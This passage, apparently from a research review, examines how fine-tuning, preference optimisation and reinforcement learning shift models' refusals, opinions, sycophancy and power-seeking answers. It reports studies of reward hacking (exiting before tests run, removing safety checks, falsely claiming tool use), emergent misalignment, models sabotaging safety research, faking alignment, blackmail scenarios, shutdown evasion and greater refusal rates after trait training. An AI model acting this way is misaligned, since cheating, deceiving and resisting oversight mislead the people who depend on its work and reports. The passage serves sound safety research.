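One pair of models does combine RLVR with a large improvement in maths. Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score rose from 64.6% to 78.2%, while its rate of harmful answers rose only from 26.0% to 28.6%. But Qwen2.5-7B is a base model, so it hadn't received the later training that makes chat models refuse harmful requests.

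### Why do the studies seem to disagree?

The studies mostly agree about models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. Cho and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both tested s1.1-32B, with different prompts and judges, and both found that it had become much less safe. Kini and colleagues found that smaller s1.1 models refused most harmless ethics questions. Across the s1.1 series, models obey legitimate instructions less, comply with harmful requests more and fail to answer many harmless questions. This fits the earlier finding that SFT on another model's answers disturbs a model more than reinforcement learning on its own samples.

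Kini and colleagues report several problems in models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, while Cho and colleagues report almost none. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. Cho and colleagues tested safety only with harmful requests, which Kini and colleagues didn't give to their GRPO models. A model could become more likely to continue offensive texts and still refuse to write malware.

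The two studies also started from different models. DeepScaleR, which accounts for most of the GRPO group's problems with bias and refusal, had been trained on R1's reasoning before reinforcement learning. The RLVR models in the other study were trained directly from ordinary Qwen2.5 models. Some of these were base models that already complied with many harmful requests, so training had less room to make them worse.

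The amount of training may matter too. Zhao and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, which went through large-scale reinforcement learning. With thinking on, it refused 95.0% of harmful requests, the same rate as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. So a model can go through extensive reinforcement learning and still refuse most harmful requests. But QwQ's developers haven't released a checkpoint from before that training, and other training steps may have preserved or restored its refusals.

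Researchers could settle the question by training a safety-trained chat model with RLVR until its maths improved as much as it did with SFT, then testing it on both harmful and harmless requests.

### Does the effect depend on size?

The clearest sign that reasoning training might make models comply with harmful requests more often comes from a different kind of training. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models repeatedly on their own predictions. In each round, a copy of the model is given extra information, such as a harmless remark, and the model learns to match the copy's predictions without that information. The newly trained model then becomes the teacher for the next round.

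The models began by safely answering or refusing a small set of harmful requests. After several rounds of training, they complied with many new harmful requests. In one version of the experiment, the compliance rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 31% to 97%, although its maths and instruction following remained intact. The researchers repeated the training on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and report that the effect was more severe in larger models.

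The same further training can therefore change a large model more than a small one. The result is probably close to a worst case, because the researchers selected the point in training with the most harmful behaviour. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not produce the effect. Larger models may also have changed more because they refused more often to begin with. Latif and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3 models gave unsafe answers most often.

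Reasoning training doesn't show the same pattern so far. After RLVR on maths, harmful answers rose by 2.3 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model and by 4.0 in the 32-billion-parameter one, but the difference between the two could easily be chance. After OpenThinker's training, refusals fell by 58 points in the smaller model and by 49 in the larger one.

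## At which stage of training do opinions, sycophancy and power-seeking answers change?

Most studies that compare refusals use a finished reasoning model and a finished chat model, which are several training stages apart. Comparing the checkpoints saved after each stage can show which stage changed the answers.

Three families of models allow this: Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, both from the Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM3, from Hugging Face. Their developers published a checkpoint for each stage along with the training data and settings, so researchers can also search the training examples for a cause or repeat a stage with one thing changed. Tülu 3 is a partial exception because it starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining text is not public. All three families go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then preference optimisation, using DPO or a close variant. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 end with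 reinforcement learning, which their developers call RLVR.

### Opinions: mostly during fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT quickly pulled a model's stances towards those in the training examples. They then continued training on UltraFeedback, a standard dataset of paired preferred and rejected answers, using three methods. PPO rewards the model with scores from a second model trained to predict preferences, while DPO and SimPO train the model directly on the pairs. The table shows the change in the share of neutral answers, in percentage points.

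| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal. The changes are smaller than the 38-point rise in neutral answers on immigration that SFT on WildChat produced, but a 24-point fall is not negligible, and SimPO also raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. It would be fairer to say that SFT sets the model's profile of answers and preference optimisation adjusts it.

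The researchers attribute the smaller effect to the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets, which usually take similar stances, so a model learns little from them about which stance to take. When the researchers built artificial pairs of answers with different stances, preference optimisation reshaped the model's values, and the outcome depended on the method.

#### Mixtures of opinions

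Liu and colleagues controlled the stances directly with their mixtures of two groups' survey answers. They reworded some of the questions in 25 ways for training and varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Their measure of a model's leaning is

agreement = n<sub>1</sub> / (n<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub>)

where n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and the second group's majority answer. Suppose that 70% of the examples are Democratic, and the trained model sides with Democrats on 90 questions and with Republicans on 10. Its agreement is 0.9, so it has exaggerated the imbalance by 0.2.

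On questions that the training had covered with different wording, the exaggeration was weakest in the two training paths that ended in GRPO. When the models reasoned before answering, much of the exaggeration disappeared, and agreement stayed close to the group's share of the training set.

GRPO also made existing leanings harder to remove. Liu and colleagues gave copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings and then tried to return them to the center. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced dataset always worked. On training paths that included GRPO, some copies kept their leaning whatever data mixture the researchers used. Both results would follow if GRPO moves opinions less than SFT does, which fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples changes the model less.

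These experiments used GRPO to reward answers to opinion questions, not maths problems. The results suggest that GRPO doesn't inherently distort opinions, but they can't show what happens to opinions when training rewards something else.

Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models on text from the models with political leanings. The smaller models picked up those leanings even when the text contained no explicit opinion questions. This makes it more plausible that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 pick up its judgements too.

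### Sycophancy: is preference training to blame?

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or candour. The usual explanation blames preference training, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this by giving three tests to every checkpoint of the three open families:

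- SycEval asks maths and medical questions and then disputes the answer with increasingly forceful rebuttals, some of which offer a justification or a citation. The score is the rate at which the model drops a correct answer for a wrong one.
- In the opinion test, users describe their background and beliefs and ask which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often the model sides with the user, so 50% would be neutral.
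- ELEPHANT scores replies to people who want advice, for example on whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

The scores below are percentages, and a higher score means more sycophancy. The last column shows the change during the final stage, RLVR.

| Test and model | Base | SFT | DPO | Final | Change in last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
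| SycEval, Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 | +4.1 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 | +0.6 |
| Opinion, Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 | +11.7 |
| Opinion, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 | +1.5 |
| ELEPHANT, Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 | −1.1 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 | +0.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is mostly in place after SFT. In all nine combinations of model and test, the score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference optimisation. The results for social sycophancy, which ELEPHANT measures, support this conclusion best, since scores rose by about 30 points during SFT and barely changed afterwards.

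The 92% figure is less informative about the opinion test, because it includes the sycophancy that the base model already had. Olmo's score rose by 21.9 points from the base model to the final one, with SFT contributing 8.0 points, DPO 2.2 and the last stage 11.7. Preference training was therefore a minor cause, as the researchers argue, but more than half of the rise came after it.

SmolLM3's sycophancy rate on SycEval fell from 65.9% in the base model to 24.5% after midtraining, then more than doubled to 53.4% after SFT. Comparing only the base and SFT checkpoints would wrongly suggest that SFT made the model less sycophantic.

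#### What did the last stage reward?

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning covers general chat as well as tasks with correct answers, so the 11.7-point rise is weaker evidence for the imitation hypothesis than it would be if that stage had rewarded only correct answers. Rewarding pleasing replies could teach the model to agree, much as preference training is thought to. Yang and colleagues compared released checkpoints and did not train a version without the chat tasks, so we can't tell from their scores how much each kind of reward contributed to the rise.

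Tülu 3's small changes are also inconclusive. Its opinion score was already 92.0% before the last stage, so it could rise by at most 8 points, while Olmo's could rise by 18. Both models had plenty of room to rise on SycEval, but Olmo's 4.1-point rise there is about as large as the margin of error for 1,000 independent questions.

#### Searching the training data

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training examples. They computed the average difference in a model's internal activity between answers that agree with the user and answers that don't. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it wrote raised sycophancy by 26.5 points on a 100-point scale in SmolLM3 and by 20.2 points in Tülu 3, which suggests that the difference captures sycophancy in those models. In Olmo 3, it raised sycophancy by only 0.8 points.

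They then measured how strongly each dataset activates the same pattern. SFT examples and preference examples scored about equally on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets. The method can't cover the last stage, because developers release only the prompts and rewards for reinforcement learning, not the model's answers. Counting examples may also understate the effect of preference optimisation, since DPO learns from the contrast between two answers.

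### When DPO more than doubled sycophancy

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answers correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 ways, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". Olmo 3 7B gave up the correct answer in 12% of cases after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed stable through RLVR.

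The preference data contained no obvious sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. The sycophancy came from which models wrote the answers. For half of the main data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. In Blank and colleagues' test, the larger model gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

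DPO can transmit this habit because of the reward that it implies. If one model C writes all the preferred answers and another model R all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels for an answer y is

r(y) = ln( p<sub>C</sub>(y) / p<sub>R</sub>(y) )

Here p<sub>C</sub>(y) and p<sub>R</sub>(y) are the probabilities that the two models would write that answer. Training therefore favours whatever C is more likely to write than R, including habits that don't appear in any of the examples. Blank and colleagues approximated this preference with the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates and trained 15 versions of Olmo with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio explained 76% of the variation in how sycophantic the trained versions were.

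The most convincing test is to swap which model's answers are labelled as preferred. The sycophancy rate was 12% before DPO. Training on this part of the data raised it to 35% when Qwen3-32B's answers were preferred and lowered it to 0.6% when Qwen3-0.6B's were. SFT on the preferred answers alone raised sycophancy by less than half as much as DPO did.

#### Do the two studies contradict each other?

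The direction of the change is the same in both. DPO made Olmo 3 more sycophantic when users disputed its answers, and Tülu 3 slightly less so. Tülu's preference data came from a varied pool of models. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in that data with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, Tülu's sycophancy rate also more than doubled.

Olmo's rise is much smaller on SycEval (3.3 points) than in Blank and colleagues' test (20 points). Before DPO, the model already gave in to SycEval's rebuttals, which offer arguments and citations, 60.5% of the time. It gave in to Blank and colleagues' challenges, most of which are blunter, only 12% of the time. DPO may have taught Olmo to give in to mere insistence, which would show up less in a test where it already gave in to arguments. Blank and colleagues also counted the same 1,000 questions at every stage, whereas the questions eligible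 to count on SycEval depend on which ones each checkpoint first answers correctly.

Preference optimisation can cause a good deal of sycophancy or remove nearly all of it, depending on who wrote the answers, so "Don't blame the preferences" is too general a conclusion.

### Sycophancy before any assistant training

A model might also drop its answer because it was unsure of it, not because the user objected. Haonan Huang and Chengkun Cai controlled for this in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which follows 741 checkpoints of 30 models from early pretraining to release. They gave each checkpoint a short moral story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They then wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable". The user replied with an opposing opinion, a bare challenge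 or a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Their main measure is

capitulation = flip rate after an opposing opinion − flip rate after a neutral remark

Near the end of its first stage of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B changed the verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark. SycEval doesn't subtract such changes from its scores, so some of the base models' high scores there probably reflect instability rather than deference.

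In most of the 30 models, capitulation was present before SFT began. In Olmo 3 7B, it rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps of midtraining, just as text containing instructions was added to the training data. In Apertus v1 8B, an open Swiss model, it stayed low until SFT and then rose from 10 to 27 points. Later training raised or lowered it, typically by about 11 points. On the moral stories, the Instruct version of Olmo 3 capitulated less than the base model and the Think version capitulated more, with differences of roughly 15 points or less.

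These results fit poorly with Blank and colleagues' rate of only 12% after SFT, but the tasks differ. A model may abandon a verdict written for it more easily than a factual answer it generated itself.

#### Models trained only with reinforcement learning

Huang and Cai also asked which stories make a model yield. Two models can yield equally often and still be vulnerable to pressure on quite different questions. To see whether an earlier checkpoint already shows the final model's pattern, they predicted how far the final model yields on each story, first from the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure and then with its answers under pressure added. The score is the share of the remaining error that the second step removes:

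I = 1 − (error with the answers under pressure) / (error without them)

A score of 1 means that the earlier checkpoint's reactions to pressure predict the final pattern perfectly, and 0 means that they add nothing.

The base model scored 0.09 for Olmo 3 7B Instruct and 0.04 for Olmo 3 7B Think, so later training changed almost the entire pattern. The five RL-Zero models are a better test of the effect of rewards because they go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

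| Reinforcement learning on | Plain dialogue format | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Code | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| General tasks | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| A mixture | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Following instructions | 0.33 | 0.05 |

Rewards for correct maths and code left the base model's pattern of vulnerability largely unchanged. Rewards for following instructions changed it most, plausibly because following instructions concerns how to respond to a user and solving an equation doesn't. The training runs may also have differed in how much they changed the model. The scores measure where a model yields, not how often, so a model could score 0.94 and still have become more sycophantic overall.

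DPO had more influence than the final stage in most models that went through both. In Olmo 3 Instruct, the pattern scored 0.53 after SFT and 0.92 after DPO, which left little for reinforcement learning to change. In Olmo 2 32B, however, most of the final pattern formed during RLVR.

#### Two sizes of the same model

Huang and Cai repeated the test on two sizes of Olmo 3, using 240 factual claims. The figures show capitulation in percentage points for the plain dialogue format.

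| Size | Base | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 39 | 50 | 68 |
| 32 billion parameters | 35 | 29 | 33 |

The base models differ by only four points. Later training made the small model yield much more, by 29 points for Think, but hardly affected the large one. In the chat format, the small model rose from 26 to 49 for Instruct and 56 for Think, while the large one went from 25 to 29 and 25. The Think models gave each verdict without reasoning first, so the difference comes from their weights.

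Size and training therefore interact here, but the larger model changed less. Tülu 3 shows the same pattern. Its 8-billion-parameter version went from 6 to 12 points between base and final model, and its 70-billion-parameter version went from 20 to 13. Meta's chat models, built from the same two base models, went from 6 to 22 at 8 billion parameters and from 20 to 9 at 70 billion.

A larger model may yield less to the user's opinion simply because it has learned more. Huang and Cai estimated how much the user's opinion and the model's independent judgement each influence the second verdict. The user's opinion had more influence at every checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but the model's judgement had more in both finished 32-billion-parameter versions. In Olmo 2, the influence of the model's judgement grew with size among finished models but not among base models, so size seems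 to matter here only when combined with later training. Huang and Cai caution that the data, objectives and length of training change along with size.

The direction varies between models. In Blank and colleagues' tests of ten finished models, larger ones were often more sycophantic. The Qwen3 pair that shaped Olmo's preference data is an extreme example.

### Power-seeking answers during reinforcement learning

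Staying switched on, acquiring resources and avoiding oversight would help an agent achieve almost any goal. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, capable agents will therefore tend to pursue these things even when their goals are very different. Reinforcement learning is an obvious stage at which to look for this tendency in language models, because it trains them directly towards an outcome.

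In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think on the 76 tasks of InstrumentalEval, which cover behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-copying, hacking and pretending to be aligned. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of at least 0.5 as power-seeking. The table shows nine of the checkpoints.

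| Checkpoint | Tasks with a power-seeking answer | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 19 | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After DPO | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| RL step 50 | 29 | 38.2% | 28–50% |
| RL step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 24–45% |
| RL step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| RL step 275 | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| RL step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| RL step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% | 9–25% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 5–20% |

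Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise during DPO and early reinforcement learning, followed by a fall. The rise during early reinforcement learning is doubtful. The rate at step 200 stands out from the checkpoints on either side by six to nine tasks, but otherwise the rate stays close to its post-DPO level for the first 350 steps. A simpler reading is that DPO raised the rate and reinforcement learning gradually lowered it.

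The choice of starting checkpoint also affects the size of the result. The researchers compared the final model with the SFT checkpoint and found a fall of 13 points, which combines the effects of DPO and reinforcement learning. The fall from the DPO checkpoint, where reinforcement learning started, is 26 points, and the two intervals don't overlap.

In preliminary results, the 32-billion-parameter version fell from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end of training, a drop of 10 tasks, the same as in the smaller model. With 76 tasks, even a fairly large difference between the two sizes could have gone unnoticed.

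#### How solid is the fall?

The abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 for the difference between SFT and the final model, while the body of the paper gives 0.009 and 0.02 for what seem to be the same two tests. The body also describes one-sided tests, which can detect only a fall in the rate. The published counts show that 13 tasks stopped producing a power-seeking answer between SFT and the final model, and 3 started to. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The fall is therefore probably real, whichever p-values are correct.

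The labels are less certain. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses and agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of them on average. At step 200, the apparent peak, agreement was 55%, little better than tossing a coin. Agreement on the final model was 88%, but two judges who each labelled a random 12% of the responses would agree 79% of the time.

Each response also had a limit of 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. If the model was still reasoning when it hit the limit, the judges saw only part of its reasoning and no final answer. The share of responses cut off this way could change during training, and a response cut off before the model has settled on a plan might look harmless. Counting how many responses hit the limit at each checkpoint would show whether this explains part of the fall.

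Alparslan and colleagues suggest that RLVR narrows a model's behaviour around reasoning that earns reward, instead of creating an open-ended drive for power. They explain this partly by a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference version. DPO has such a constraint, but Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, so the penalty can't explain the fall during that stage. The chat tasks in that stage are another possible cause, since rewarding acceptable replies could discourage talk of evading shutdown.

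### What the stages imply for the two hypotheses

Opinions shift early in SFT, which is itself imitation. If imitation kept values humanlike until rewards for correct answers disturbed them, we would expect most of the change in the last stage instead. The model imitates the public at large in pretraining, but in SFT it imitates a much smaller set of chosen answers, many of them written by other models. The imitation hypothesis can still be true, but only in a weaker form, in which a model's values resemble those in its most recent examples rather than those of people in general.

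The evidence on the effect of the rewards themselves is mixed. Olmo's 11.7-point rise in siding with users is the strongest evidence of a harmful effect, but it comes from a stage with mixed rewards. The RL-Zero models trained on maths and code, where the reward is purest, kept most of their base model's pattern of answers. The fall in power-seeking answers is evidence against the fear that training for outcomes creates a desire for power, at least in this model family.

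The sycophancy results don't support the scale hypothesis either. If size alone were the cause, base models of different sizes would already differ, and the difference would persist through later training. But the two Olmo 3 base models are about equally sycophantic. Llama's larger base model is more sycophantic than its smaller one, but the gap nearly disappears after Tülu 3's training and reverses after Meta's.

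## Does the content of rewards and texts matter more than the amount of training?

The content of a model's rewards and training texts may matter more than the model's size or the amount of reinforcement learning it gets. Huang and Cai's results suggest this, since rewards for following instructions changed where a model gives in to pressure far more than rewards for maths did. When researchers change only the rewards and keep the model, method and amount of training the same, they find large effects that spread to unrelated requests. Training on documents about how AI systems behave also has an effect, but a little conflicting training later can cancel it.

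### Rewarding wrong answers

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Because they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model could have picked up an attitude from the wording of the answers it copied. In reinforcement learning, a model has no answers to copy and receives only a number for each answer it writes.

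In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers tried the same thing with reinforcement learning on o3-mini. The training requests asked for code or for advice on health, law or car maintenance, and graders rewarded inaccurate answers in some runs and accurate answers in others. Rewarding inaccurate answers made the models increasingly misaligned on 44 unrelated prompts, such as a request for ways to make money quickly. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Both kinds of run used the same algorithm, so the cause must be what the graders rewarded.

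The starting model mattered too. A "helpful-only" version of o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained without safety data, became substantially more misaligned than the standard version. In SFT on GPT-4o, earlier safety training made no such difference. The researchers suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. This fits the earlier point that a reward can only strengthen what the model already writes at least occasionally.

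No developer would deliberately reward false medical advice, so the experiment shows what a bad reward can do but doesn't show the effect of ordinary rewards. The experiment also used a language model as the grader, rather than a program that checks a final answer.

### Why would bad car advice lead to crime?

After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked how to make money quickly. To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features. From its 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened each one while the model wrote.

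One feature controlled misalignment more than any other. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary web text, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

Their explanation is that a model learns to write as many different characters during pretraining, including bad ones. A character who gives reckless advice is more likely to give the wrong answers in the training data, so training on those answers strengthens that character, along with its other habits. Through the same process, RLVR spreads an unrewarded trait that correlates with success. The reasoning of the helpful-only o3-mini supports this explanation, because after training on insecure code the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

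If this account is right, a model with emergent misalignment may still be imitating human writing, specifically the villains in it. The reward then seems to determine which of the people who wrote the training text the model resembles, whereas under the imitation hypothesis, rewards pull the model away from those people.

Little training is needed to make a model misaligned, and even less to reverse the effect. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples produced misalignment when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad, and the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of answers were bad. The insecure-code model's misalignment fell to 0.1% after 35 small training steps on secure code, and to 0.5% after 35 steps on correct health advice.

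Mistakes written by people had a much weaker effect. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable code from public projects or on wrong answers to maths questions, the toxic persona feature was only weakly active. These models gave some misaligned answers, but mostly when their output was also becoming garbled. One possible reason is that an honest mistake doesn't imply a bad character in the way that cartoonishly harmful advice does. However, the human examples also differed from the synthetic ones in style and subject, which may explain the weaker effect instead.

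### When the checking program rewards cheating

Training that rewards correct answers can also reward bad behaviour by accident. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in the check to earn its reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests run.

Such flaws are common in real training. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a developer's report on reinforcement learning, describes 305 fixes to the training tasks and their checks, across 114 code repositories, during a single run. One public collection of coding tasks let the model find the official solution in the project's history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports reward hacking in early experiments. Its developers built an agent solely to look for leaks and loopholes, and repaired the tasks until it couldn't find any more. Rewards meant for correct answers may therefore include an unknown number of rewards for cheating.

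Researchers disagree about whether cheating in code spreads to other behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a model from the o3-mini family trained on programming tasks with a weak grader and ended up cheating about 80% of the time. With a strict grader, the rate stayed near zero. The cheating model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 prompts, but it more often claimed to have used tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its task.

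In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught models about possible hacks and then trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that allowed those hacks. At about the time the models learned to use the hacks, they also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims.

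#### The same cheating with a different meaning

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Jose and Stastny made the tests wrong for 103 programming problems, so that an honest solution would fail, and the prompt hinted at ways to cheat. They trained the model with GRPO for only 24 steps of four problems each. By the end, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

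They measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor, and two came from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to prevent the installation of a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose as cheating became more common, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

The most informative result comes from inoculation prompting, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had found to be the most reliable remedy. Jose and Stastny added a note to the training prompt, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. The note changed the meaning that the prompt gave to cheating, but not the model's size, the algorithm, the number of steps or the rewarded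 act.

This strongly supports the view that content matters, but it doesn't hold everywhere. Jose and Stastny cite another replication in which inoculation prompting brought no measurable benefit. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on varied coding tasks with loopholes. Both models learned to cheat, including on new kinds of task, but neither became severely misaligned, even though the trained gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. The lack of severe misalignment counts against a simple version of the persona account, in which a model that sees itself as a cheat would also behave badly elsewhere.

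Models can also learn to cheat during SFT. Khalifa and Khan (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that this can happen when as little as 1% of the examples a model imitates contain cheating. Later reinforcement learning strengthened the cheating and spread it to other kinds of task. A change that appears during reinforcement learning may therefore have started in a small part of the earlier data.

Developers can also address reward hacking without changing the prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation prompting with penalising the cheating that a detector catches, using a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With the best remedies, the model performed about as well as one trained without the loophole.

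### Rewarding good conduct

Rewarding one kind of good behaviour might make a model better in general, if rewarding one kind of bad behaviour can make it worse. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They listed 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, and had a language model generate difficult conversations in which each trait matters. In one, a user wants to publish a medical claim that rests on a study nobody can find. The model should withdraw the claim and say what the evidence supports.

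The researchers trained two models with the same amount of computing. One used only OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with the new conversations and rewarded the desired trait. The second model scored higher on 44 of 53 separate tests, by 9.1 percentage points on average. These included tests of deception, reward hacking and honesty under pressure (MASK). Its scores were significantly higher on 30 tests and significantly lower on three, in the statistical sense.

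In a stricter version, the 5% contained only conversations about health. The table shows the effect on four tests unrelated to health. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Test | Standard training | With 5% health conversations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 | +26.4 |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 | +6.8 |
| Questions about the model's goals and preferences | 94.0 | 98.3 | +4.3 |
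| Not giving misaligned answers | 84.0 | 87.7 | +3.7 |

The last difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Overall, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests.

#### Was it the conversations or the reward?

To test whether the extra conversations would have helped regardless of what was rewarded, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same mixed conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten tests, whereas rewarding the traits had brought significant gains on seven of them. This is the cleanest comparison of content with amount, because only the reward differed while the prompts and computing power stayed the same.

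The trait-trained model improved partly by being more cautious. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard model, and 2.7% in everyday conversation, compared with 1.5%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered.

A bigger uncertainty is how much two training runs differ by chance. The error bars cover variation between test questions, not between runs. The trait-trained model also gained 7.1 points on a software engineering test, which is surprising because its training conversations were about honesty and fairness. Some of the differences may therefore be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain all of them, because the model trained with the helpfulness reward stayed close to the standard model.

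It is also unclear whether the reward strengthened a single underlying trait. If good conduct had one main source, models' scores on different tests should rise and fall together. Among OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the scores were only weakly related, with an average rank correlation of 0.11.

#### Does good character survive bad rewards?

Developers often use character training, which teaches a model to follow a written set of principles. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, gave this training to gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, and then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded misbehaviour. After this reinforcement learning, the original model lied more often on MASK, while the character-trained models' rate of lying barely rose.

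Character training did not stop the models from learning the misbehaviour, but it seems to have limited how far the damage spread. The models usually justified the misbehaviour in their reasoning by arguing that their rules didn't apply.

In the same study, one character-trained model lied more after training that rewarded cheating in code. Lying also rose after training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that the researchers had not made easy to cheat. Outcome training might therefore make a model somewhat less honest even when nobody intends to reward bad behaviour. These results come from one model with 20 billion parameters.

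### Texts about how AI systems behave

Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to research on how AI could go wrong, and a model may draw on it when it has to speak as an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, the researchers removed most discussion of AI from the training data. For two others, they added synthetic articles, stories and papers, about 1% of the total, in which AIs act either well or badly when the stakes are high.

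They then gave the models situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the official specification or to its own values. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices before any assistant training. The researchers had written documents to match only some of the questions.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
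|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI. The result on questions without matching documents is important because the researchers had produced about 2,800 documents for each of the other questions, and a model could do well on those partly by remembering similar stories.

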